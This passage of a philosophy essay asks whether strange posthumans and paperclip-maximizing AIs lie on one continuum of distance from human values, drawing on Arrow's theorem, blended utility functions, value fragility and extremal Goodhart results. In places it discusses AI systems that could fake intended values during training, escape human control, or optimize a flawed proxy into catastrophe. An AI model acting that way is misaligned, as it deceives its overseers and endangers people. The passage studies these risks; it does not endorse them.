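The proof starts with a candidate, b, that is furthest from us in every respect and therefore overall. We then move b from last place to first, one respect at a time, until it is closest in all of them and therefore overall. b can never be in the middle of the overall ordering. If it were, with candidate a closer than b and candidate c further away, we could move c ahead of a in every respect without changing how either compares with b. Condition 4 would then keep a ahead of c overall, while condition 3 would put c ahead of a. So b must jump from last to first overall when we change a single respect. The rest of the proof shows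 that this respect prevails in all other comparisons too.

Condition 4 is the least obvious of the five. The Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place in a ranking, violates it. With 3 points for closest, 2 for the middle and 1 for furthest, all three beings in the table get 6 points each. If we add an octopus, which feels things and cares about its own comfort, the points become 4, 3, 2 and 1. If it comes second in experience, third in what it wants and last in concepts, the bliss maximizer gets 9 points and the posthumans 8. Adding the octopus has made the bliss maximizer count as closer to us than the posthumans, although neither of them has changed.

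Using scores instead of rankings does not solve the problem if each measure has its own interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Suppose the posthumans score 0.9 for shared concepts and 0.1 for experience, while the bliss maximizer scores 0.4 and 0.8. The totals are 1.0 and 1.2, so the bliss maximizer is closer. But on an interval scale, we can double all the scores for concepts without changing what they represent. The totals become 1.9 and 1.6, and the posthumans are closer.

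Morreau shows that this problem is general. On an interval scale, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 become 1 and 0 if we double them and subtract 0.8. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 also become 1 and 0 if we multiply them by 100 and subtract 50. So when we look at only two candidates, as condition 4 requires, we can't tell a large lead from a tiny one. The scores contain no more usable information than the rankings did, so the theorem still applies.

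### Trading one respect against another

To avoid a dictator, a gain in one respect has to be able to make up for a loss in another. Morreau doubts that it generally can, and borrows an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A book bound in blue morocco, a goatskin leather, is somewhat like one bound in red morocco. If we rebind it in blue calfskin, it becomes less like the red one. Dyeing the calfskin red would improve the match in colour, but that wouldn't make up for the worse match in leather. Morreau also asks how much warmer or cooler a man would have to become to be as similar to you as he was before he gained a little weight, and finds it hard to believe that the question has even a rough answer.

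Kroedel and Huber draw a milder conclusion in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*. They accept that rankings alone can't determine overall similarity, but they think the respects can still be traded against each other. The example of the books shows at most that leather always outranks colour when nothing else counts. Suppose Jones is heavier and much hotter than you. If he gains a kilogram, he needs to cool only a little to stay as similar to you as he was, but if he gains a hundred, he needs to cool enormously. Exactly how much he needs to cool is vague, much as it is vague how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a large gain still requires more cooling than a small one.

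They propose giving each candidate a number for how far away it is in each respect and adding the numbers with weights:

overall distance = m₁·r₁ + m₂·r₂ + … ,

where r₁ is the distance in the first respect and m₁ is its weight. Their example is a university department that hires Alice, who has one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles but no book, and Charlotte has a book but no articles. Brenda's record seems more like Alice's than Charlotte's does. If Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's record would seem more like Alice's. Any weight that makes a book worth between 3 and 39 articles gives both answers, so nobody has to know the exact weight.

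This is a good reply to the claim that trades are impossible, and rough trades between values seem possible too. Posthumans who lost our concept of tact but were otherwise just like us would surely be closer to us than posthumans who kept it but stopped caring whether children suffered. But the weights set how much of one respect is worth how much of another, and Arrow's conditions don't allow for that comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen found that numerical strengths of preference don't avoid the impossibility unless we can compare them between people. Although hiring committees have some practice at comparing books with articles, nobody has any at comparing shared concepts with shared experience.

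### Finding comparable units

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, points out that we can sometimes compare two respects without a common unit. If both scales have a true zero and no negative values, we can compare percentage differences. Suppose posthuman Q is 0.2 from us in what it wants and 0.5 in concepts, while posthuman R is 0.3 from us in both. R is 50% further than Q in what it wants and 40% closer in concepts. One way to combine the distances is to multiply them, which gives 0.10 for Q and 0.09 for R, so R is slightly closer. Changing the units can't reverse this ranking, because it multiplies both products by the same number.

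Multiplying the distances fails when one of them is zero. The paperclip maximizer trained on human writing is at distance zero from us in concepts, so the product is also zero, and the combined measure would treat its values as identical to ours.

The respects may also need different kinds of scale. We might be able to measure wants on an interval scale, reflective approval as a share of the best possible future, and experience only by ranking. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for cases where groups of respects have different kinds of scale and we can't compare one group with another. Under conditions much like Arrow's, and provided that tiny changes never reverse a clear result, one group alone determines the overall result, and the others can't even break ties.

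Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that the theorem treats real changes as if they were changes of unit. All the lengths in a table may double because somebody switched from inches to half inches, or because the objects became twice as long. Likewise, the distance between our concepts and the posthumans' may double because somebody changed the scale, or because the posthumans forgot much of what we mean by "cruel". A rule for combining the measures shouldn't be sensitive to the change of scale, but it can be sensitive to the forgetting. Once we keep track of the units, many such rules become possible. The reply therefore removes an obstacle to combining the measures, though Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular rule.

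We could put the measures in the same units by converting everything into regret. If the human H values the posthuman P's world only for its joy, a loss of experience there raises H's regret from 4 points to 10, so experience is measured in the same points as everything else. However, this replaces the other measures with regret instead of combining them. A paperclip maximizer that shares our concepts counts as no closer to us than one that doesn't, because H loses 10 points whether or not the maximizer understands cruelty. That is sensible if we are deciding whom to leave the future to, but anyone who considers shared understanding a kind of closeness in itself will find the measure incomplete.

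### Fewer cases

A rule might work if it didn't have to handle every combination of rankings. For example, majority rule works for three candidates and an odd number of respects if one candidate is not furthest from us in any respect. This follows from a result about voting that Duncan Black published in 1948. The three beings in the table don't meet this condition, because each is furthest from us in one respect.

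In later work on how scientists choose between theories, Morreau argued that some rankings could not have been different. A theory can't become simpler without becoming another theory, so a rule for choosing between theories doesn't have to cover cases in which the same theory is simpler. Some facts about values also seem fixed in this way. A paperclip maximizer that came to want friendship would no longer be a paperclip maximizer, though it could be one whether or not it felt anything.

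Okasha grants much of this but replies that many restricted ranges of cases lead to the same impossibility. He reports a partial result by John Weymark for two respects, one with a fixed ranking and one with a ranking that can vary, where neither ranking allows ties. A rule without a dictator exists in this case, but among any three candidates, a single respect still decides at least one of the comparisons. Hedden and Nebel add that even if a ranking could not have been different, we may not know what it is. We don't know which future beings will feel anything, so a rule for comparing them should work whether or not they do.

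### Accepting gaps

We can also leave some pairs unranked. Under the simplest rule of this kind, one being is closer than another only if it is at least as close in every respect and closer in at least one. The resulting ranking, called a partial order, has no cycles and needs no weights, but it doesn't rank any of the three beings in the table against each other. Morreau objects that such a rule leaves too many gaps to support theories like Lewis's, which need an answer in nearly every case. Someone comparing possible successors to humanity can tolerate more gaps, because knowing that one is better than another is useful even if a third can't be ranked.

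Rough weights can settle some comparisons that dominance leaves open. Suppose P is 0.26 from us in what it wants and 0.3 in concepts, while the paperclip maximizer trained on human writing is at 0.73 and 0. P doesn't dominate, but its weighted total is lower whenever concepts get less than about 61% of the weight. People who disagree about the exact weight can still agree that P is closer if they all keep the weight on concepts below that level.

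It is often more informative to report the separate results as a profile. For P and the original maximizer C, which we can now suppose has no feelings and no training on human writing, the profile looks like this:

| Respect | Strange posthuman P | Paperclip maximizer C |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from H in what it wants | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Experience | Has it and gives it weight | Neither |
| Our evaluative concepts | Shares many | Shares almost none |
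| H's considered score for the world it would make | 0.6 | 0 |

P is closer to us than the maximizer in every row, so it is closer overall whatever weights we choose, and Arrow's theorem doesn't undermine that ranking. The comparison holds even for very strange posthumans, as long as they still want much of what we want, feel things and care about feeling, keep more of our concepts than the maximizer has, and would make a world that we would value more on reflection.

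If the maximizer is trained on human writing, it beats P on concepts, unless we count only concepts of things a being pursues for their own sake. The result also depends on which respects we compare. If we add how easily we can understand a being's goal, C wins that row. Someone deciding whom to leave the future to has little reason to add it, since a goal that is easy to understand can still leave nothing we value. Loss of experience is a more serious problem for the comparison. If P's people no longer feel anything and the maximizer feels a thrill at every paperclip, P no longer wins every row, and we can't say which is closer overall without deciding how much experience matters compared with everything else.

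## Whether the paperclip maximizer and strange posthumans lie on one continuum

A series of small changes could lead from our values to a paperclip maximizer's as well as to those of strange posthumans, because we can blend any two utility functions in any proportion. People who say that the posthumans differ from us in degree, and the maximizer in kind, often imagine that small changes could lead only to the posthumans' values.

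### Blending two goals

To blend the human H with the paperclip maximizer C, we give C's scores a weight t between 0 and 1, and H's scores the rest:

blended score = (1 − t)·(H's score) + t·(C's score).

With t = 0.3, the blended agent gives the human-like civilization 7.3, the alien civilization 4.2, the universe of paperclips 3 and the universe of suffering −7. We can turn H into C in steps as small as we like by raising t. We could turn H into a stamp collector or a lover of suffering the same way, so we learn almost nothing from the existence of a path.

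The agent's scores change smoothly with t, but its favourite future changes abruptly. The human-like civilization scores 10 − 9t and the universe of paperclips scores 10t, so the two are equal when t is 10/19, or about 0.53. As t rises past that point, the agent switches from building the human-like civilization, which is worth 10 to H, to filling the universe with paperclips, which is worth 0 to H.

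Blending H with the strange posthuman P also produces a switch. The human-like civilization scores 10 − 6t and the alien but joyful one scores 6 + 4t, so they are equal when t is 0.4. Past that point the agent prefers the alien civilization, which is worth 6 by H's values instead of 10. Both paths have a threshold where a tiny change in values switches the outcome, but the loss by H's values is much larger on the path to C.

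We can't judge which agent is further from H by how early the switch comes, because that depends on how the scores are scaled. If we multiply C's scores by 10, which doesn't change what C wants, the switch moves from 0.53 to 0.10. If we divide each agent's scores by their standard deviation, as the correlation distance does, the switch comes at 0.38 for C and 0.37 for P. The size of the drop is more informative, because it is measured in H's own points and rescaling C's or P's scores doesn't affect it.

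The correlation distance doesn't reveal the threshold either. At the switch to paperclips, the blended agent is 0.28 from H, barely further than P, which is at 0.26. Two agents on either side of the switch are almost the same distance from H, yet one would make H's favourite world and the other a worthless one. Worst-case regret, which STARC's bounds track, doesn't jump at the switch, because even an agent just short of it would give up the civilization for paperclips in return for almost nothing.

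### Dividing the universe

So far the agent has had to choose one future for the whole universe. Suppose instead that it can spend some resources on a human-like civilization and the rest on paperclips, and that both goals have diminishing returns. If value grows with the square root of resources, four times the resources are worth only twice as much. The agent then maximizes

(1 − t)·√(share for the civilization) + t·√(share for paperclips),

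and the best share for paperclips is t²/(t² + (1 − t)²). The table assumes that H's own returns also follow the square root, and it ignores the few paperclips that a civilization would contain.

| Weight on paperclips | Worth to H if the agent must choose one future | Share for paperclips if it can divide the universe | Worth to H of the divided universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 9.9 |
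| 0.4 | 10 | 31% | 8.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 69% | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 99% | 1.1 |

When the agent can divide the universe, the jump disappears. H still loses nearly everything as t approaches 1, but no single small increase in t causes that loss.

The more slowly returns diminish, the more the slope resembles a jump. If doubling the resources makes a goal 87% more valuable, instead of 41% as with the square root, raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the share for paperclips from 12% to 88%. If returns don't diminish at all, the change is a jump again. So whether a threshold lies between us and the maximizer depends on both the weight an agent gives each goal and how much it still wants more of something it already has a lot of.

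### Fragile values

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it inherits human values in detail. He would still be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who enjoy pleasures he can't imagine and whose life stories he could never understand. But he thought such a future would come about only if its makers wanted something like it, and that most other goals lead to endless repetition of something pointless.

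He gave examples of minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind that doesn't get bored might replay one perfect experience forever. Another might want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, and so live forever in a pleasant illusion. A third might have all our values except concern for experience.

One way to understand these examples is to multiply the factors that make a future good instead of adding them, as the research group Forethought does in *Better Futures* (2025). Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future with nine perfect scores and one zero averages 0.9, but its product is 0. Even a future that scores 0.9 on all ten has a product of only 0.35.

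Those two futures are very different, though, and in all of Yudkowsky's examples a component of value is missing entirely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the examples show only that removing a component is disastrous, and are little evidence about what happens when each component is slightly wrong. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. She thinks that people would make a similar mistake, such as forgetting boredom, if they tried to write down human values from memory, and that an AI trained on a lot of human data would be less likely to make it.

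Her comparison is fair but limited. The stronger argument for fragility depends on a search for the most extreme option, and a program that draws faces doesn't search for the most extreme face.

### Searching too hard

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Exam results are a good guide to what students know until the students have enough reason to cheat. In the version called extremal Goodhart, the problem comes from searching a very large space of possibilities. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with ours about the futures we usually consider, but a very capable agent would also consider vast numbers of futures that nobody has thought of. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the worry, if the agreement breaks down among those futures, the agent's favourite may be no better for us than a random arrangement of matter.

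Whether this happens depends on how common large errors are. Suppose an AI scores futures as H does, but with a random error in every score, and it can choose from the original four futures and a million others that H scores at 0. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest will be about 5, so the AI will almost certainly still choose the human-like civilization, which H scores at 10. If large errors are more common, so that the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x², the largest of a million will typically be around 1,000, and the AI will choose a future that is worthless to H. With only the original four futures, even these errors would rarely change its choice.

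Bell-curve errors would also ruin the choice, but only if the AI could choose from something like 10²³ worthless futures. The choice would improve if some of the additional futures were much better than any H had thought of. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens to a goal when someone selects for ever higher scores on a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising along with the proxy. If they are independent, with variances of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal.

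In their other case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives the goal to zero. In one version, a tenfold rise in the proxy score comes with a hundredfold drop in the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this connection between error and goal, so they proved that such a collapse is possible but not that it is likely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes intermediate cases, in which optimizing becomes less useful, then useless and finally harmful as extreme errors become more common. Nobody knows which case describes the difference between our values and an AI's, or between ours and a posthuman's.

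Experiments in small artificial worlds give mixed results. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, blended a true reward function with a random one, as we blended H with C, and trained agents on the blends with increasing intensity. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They explain the fall with geometry. Picture all the ways an agent could behave as points in a solid with flat sides and corners, where the best behaviour is always at a corner. The agent starts inside and moves in the direction of the blended reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises until the agent reaches a side. The agent then has to slide along the side, which may take it towards a corner that is bad by the true reward. As the angle between the two rewards grows, the best corner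 for the blend suddenly changes, and the trained agent's behaviour changes with it. H's loss at t = 0.53 comes from a switch of this kind.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a much gloomier result about agents that judge only outcomes. They compare two agents whose goals have nothing to do with ours. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A brilliantly capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two, and they calculate how much information about our preferences a capable agent's goal must contain to avoid one. The minimum is

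(1 / the chance of attaining a particular outcome) × (a number of bits that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer).

The formula includes the first factor because an agent that aims for one good outcome may find it unattainable and need a long list of alternatives. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the relevant figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and a capable agent has a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any particular outcome. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than an ordinary phone photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues expect the real number of bits to be prohibitively large because an outcome is an entire history, which could take terabytes to describe.

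Their theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so we could infer nothing about H's view of a civilization with green houses from knowing that H loves one with blue houses. They relax this by putting similar outcomes into groups with the same value, but the groups remain independent. Real human values have far more pattern, and an agent that learned the pattern would need much less information. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how value could be fragile than about how fragile it is. The theorem also doesn't depend on ancestry, so if its assumptions hold, its negative conclusion applies to a capable posthuman with a slightly different goal as much as to an AI.

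### The argument turned on humans

Carlsmith pursues this last point in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experiences forever or live in a machine that supplied them. If Yudkowsky's examples are right, these people are paperclip maximizers relative to him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to end suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

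He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so any of them will do for that stretch. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Moral systems similarly agree about everyday matters such as stealing from the poor, but diverge when people follow them to extremes.

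If any small difference in values leads to a worthless future, none of us can trust anyone else with great power. We can't trust our own future selves either, since a book or a love affair might change our values slightly. Carlsmith calls this attitude a deeper atheism, because someone who holds it has faith only in their present self. He doesn't accept it. He thinks a great many humans would make a future much better than paperclips, and that we should reexamine the assumptions that lead us to distrust everyone.

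Part of the slide from strange posthumans to paperclips comes from confusing a future that falls short of the best with one that is worthless. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, and argues that it might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. A theory that values total happiness, for instance, would prefer a vastly larger population. Today, money and education improve people's lives whether a good life consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship, but a civilization able to design new minds could provide a great deal of one and none of the others. These are good reasons to think human-run futures could waste a lot of value. But even a future with a tenth of the best possible value would be far better than a universe of paperclips, which has none.

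Hanson made a related charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025. As he paraphrases them, you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how evolution or training produced it. They argue that nobody could have foreseen that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, and that we likewise can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful. They add that most of the things these AIs might want would lead them to kill us. Hanson objects that this argument applies to any descendants whom training or natural selection has changed, so to be safe we would have to prevent every changed group that might one day outgrow us.

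He also doubts that past training tells us nothing, and that all our influence has to come early. We might have a long time to respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what we like. One reader, Falk Lieder, thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals simple detectors for useful things, and new foods can set them off. Another, Erich Grunewald, replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasticism.

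Hanson is right that the argument, as he paraphrases it, doesn't distinguish AIs from our changed descendants, but it doesn't follow that the two are equally dangerous. H loses little or nothing unless the other agent's values differ enough and the agent can pursue them without restraint. Our descendants might differ less than AIs do, or have less power over one another.

### What could soften the threshold

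Some people hope that careful reflection would bring human values together. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AIs might never agree with us, because an agent can discover that its beliefs are false when events surprise it, but surprises don't correct its goals. The same is true of humans. If people would nevertheless converge because good reasoning leads to certain values, a reflective AI might converge on them too. If they would converge because they have similar brains, the hope applies to humans and perhaps to their uploads, but not to an AI built differently. Only convergence that depends on similar brains would put posthumans closer to us than AIs are.

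Values could also saturate, meaning that more resources eventually add little, as in the divided universe. This helps only if all of an agent's goals saturate. Suppose an agent's concern for flourishing grows with the square root of the number of galaxies devoted to it, while its concern for paperclips grows in direct proportion. Even if paperclips have a weight of only 0.01, an agent with a hundred billion galaxies does best by keeping about 2,450 for flourishing and turning the rest into paperclips. A person whose own wishes saturate might be content with 2,450 galaxies, but someone who values every flourishing galaxy equally would have lost almost everything. Carlsmith asks whether, if saturation makes humans safe for one another, we could also build AIs whose goals saturate.

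Sharing power makes exact agreement less necessary. Humans have never had identical values, and Carlsmith thinks we live together partly because nobody can impose an ideal future on everyone else. One of his readers points out that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and we don't usually think this makes us worse off. The other parties' values still matter, though. Suppose H controls a fifth of the universe and values each part in proportion to its size. The whole is worth 6.8 to H if P controls the rest, but only 2 if C does. Carlsmith observes that a society of staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers may be only slightly better than a single paperclip maximizer, and that humans need enough power to keep their share.

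Some mathematical results are also reassuring. STARC's bound on worst-case regret means that, in a fixed, finite environment, agents whose values are close enough to ours can't do us much harm. Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry to find a safe point at which to stop training. Their method requires an upper limit on the angle between the true reward and the agent's. It prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting an agent's capabilities can make an imperfect goal useful.

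These results don't refute extremal Goodhart, because the constant in the regret bound can grow as the environment does. H's favourite held up with a million bell-curve errors but not with 10²³. We can't say how large the constant would be for a universe of posthumans or superintelligent AIs. An engineer might also be able to stop a machine in training from optimizing too hard, but no one could easily do that with posthumans.

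### How far human values can move

If human values can't move far and AI values can be anything, a gap might separate posthumans from most AIs even though a path of possible agents connects them. Grace told Hanson that biology keeps humans near a core of values. In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed features he believed were common to all known societies, including music, play, jokes, hospitality and mourning. Societies disagree about whom to mourn and what to joke about, so the list allows for large differences, but it suggests that those differences have so far stayed within limits.

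Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, said in an online discussion that without new technology, human values would "certainly not" drift arbitrarily far. He thinks agriculture and industry have changed societies much more than random drift has. Farming led to states, slavery and stricter hierarchies, though nobody chose those results. People's values also changed, in significant part because their economy had changed first. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

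Another participant thought that the values of people 150,000 years ago were not very different from ours on an absolute scale. A third pointed out that India has had much higher rates of vegetarianism than China for centuries, which matters enormously if factory farming is one of the main causes of suffering today. So even values that differ only slightly can have very different effects. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can be important and last for a thousand years or more.

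A reader of the discussion quoted Hanson, who takes the opposing view and sees no obvious limit to the values that human culture can produce. He expects genetic engineering to allow further changes, and uploads to be at least as changeable as we are, because someone could modify their brains directly. He accepts that AIs could in principle have any values, but expects the first ones to resemble the people they replace. Garfinkel replied that biology gives humans at least very strong biases towards certain values, which AIs need not have.

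I find Garfinkel's position more convincing for the past, and Hanson's for the distant future.

People in every culture so far have had roughly the same brains. Once people can edit their brains or run copies of them on computers, biology will no longer guarantee that similarity. Posthumans would still have a different starting point from AIs, since the first people to modify themselves would choose the changes using human values. But each later generation would choose using the values the previous one left it, and competition might reward changes that nobody wanted.

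AIs' values can already change more easily than ours, as Qwen2.5 showed when a single prompt greatly changed its score for power. This also works in our favour. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom one of Hanson's readers quotes, compares AIs to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders control which ones reproduce and have ruthlessly selected against aggression. He thinks AIs are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, and an AI that escaped human control could become feral.

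Grace adds that human values occupy a region, not a point, because people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. If an AI's values fell inside that region, leaving the future to it would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other humans. She thinks training on human examples could well produce such an AI. But she admits that training might instead produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. The range of possible AI values therefore includes the human region and extends far beyond it, and the important question is where in that range the AIs we build will fall.

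### Whether descent makes values closer

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the British philosopher David Roden defines posthumans without mentioning their values. He rejects the idea that humans share an essence that posthumans would lack. He describes a network, the Wide Human, of biological humans and the languages, tools, domestic animals and institutions that depend on them. A posthuman is a being that has left this network through technological change and can act independently of it, or a descendant of such a being. Descendants include beings we make as well as those born to us.

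By this definition, a posthuman could be a human who becomes an upload and leaves for another star, or a paperclip maximizer that human engineers built and then lost control of. An event in their history separates both from us, much as going feral separates a dog from pets. We can therefore call a being posthuman before we know anything about what it wants. This fits Roden's view that we can't know what posthumans would be like until some exist. But it also means we can't use the definition to measure how far their values are from ours, since the upload might want exactly what it wanted the day before it left.

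Descent is still useful evidence of shared values. Children resemble their parents because they inherit genes and learn from the people who raise them, so if we knew only that one being was our grandchild and another came from a distant planet, we would expect the grandchild's values to be closer to ours. The evidence weakens with every generation that might have changed something, and direct knowledge of what a being wants can replace it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and suggests that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these, even though they would be unrelated to us. The inheritance he considers essential is one of values, which engineers could in principle pass on to a machine as parents do to a child.

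Some people care about descent for its own sake. If H raised its score for the alien civilization from 6 to 8 because its people are our descendants, the correlation distance from H to P would fall from 0.26 to 0.21, and H would lose 2 points instead of 4 at the switch between H and P. This is a legitimate preference, but it brings H closer to P only because P also values that civilization. If P valued only paperclips, caring about descent wouldn't make H's goals more like P's.

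### Three answers about kind

If a difference in kind means a missing feature, the pure maximizer C differs from us in kind. It gives no weight to joy or suffering, and by Berlin's test we can't understand its goal as the pursuit of a value. P doesn't differ from us in this way because it cares about joy, though posthumans who had lost both experience and their concern for it would lack the same feature as C. Knowing whether an agent has the feature doesn't help much in predicting what it will do, because a tiny weight on joy may have no effect. Real AIs trained on human data may well have a trace of concern for us, but that alone would not make them safe.

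There is no permanent gap, because every blend of H and C, or of H and P, is a possible agent. A gap between the human region and some group of AIs could exist at a particular time, and it would be useful to know about, but engineers could fill it by building the agents in between. Posthumans could also fill it from the other side by modifying themselves, or they might open a new gap if one group changed quickly and no others followed. So far as gaps are concerned, posthumans and AIs lie on one continuum, and which parts of it are empty depends on which agents people build or become.

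The threshold is the most important sense in which the two differ, but it appears only under certain conditions. If one agent decides the whole future and wants ever more of its favourite thing, a small change in values between H and C can turn the future from H's best into one that is worthless to H, while the corresponding change between H and P does H much less harm. If goals saturate or several parties share the universe, the loss can be gradual instead. This difference in kind is superficial in Adler's sense, because it rests on a difference in degree. The threshold also doesn't always separate posthumans from AIs, since a posthuman's values could drift past it, and an AI could care enough about what we care about to be on our side of it.
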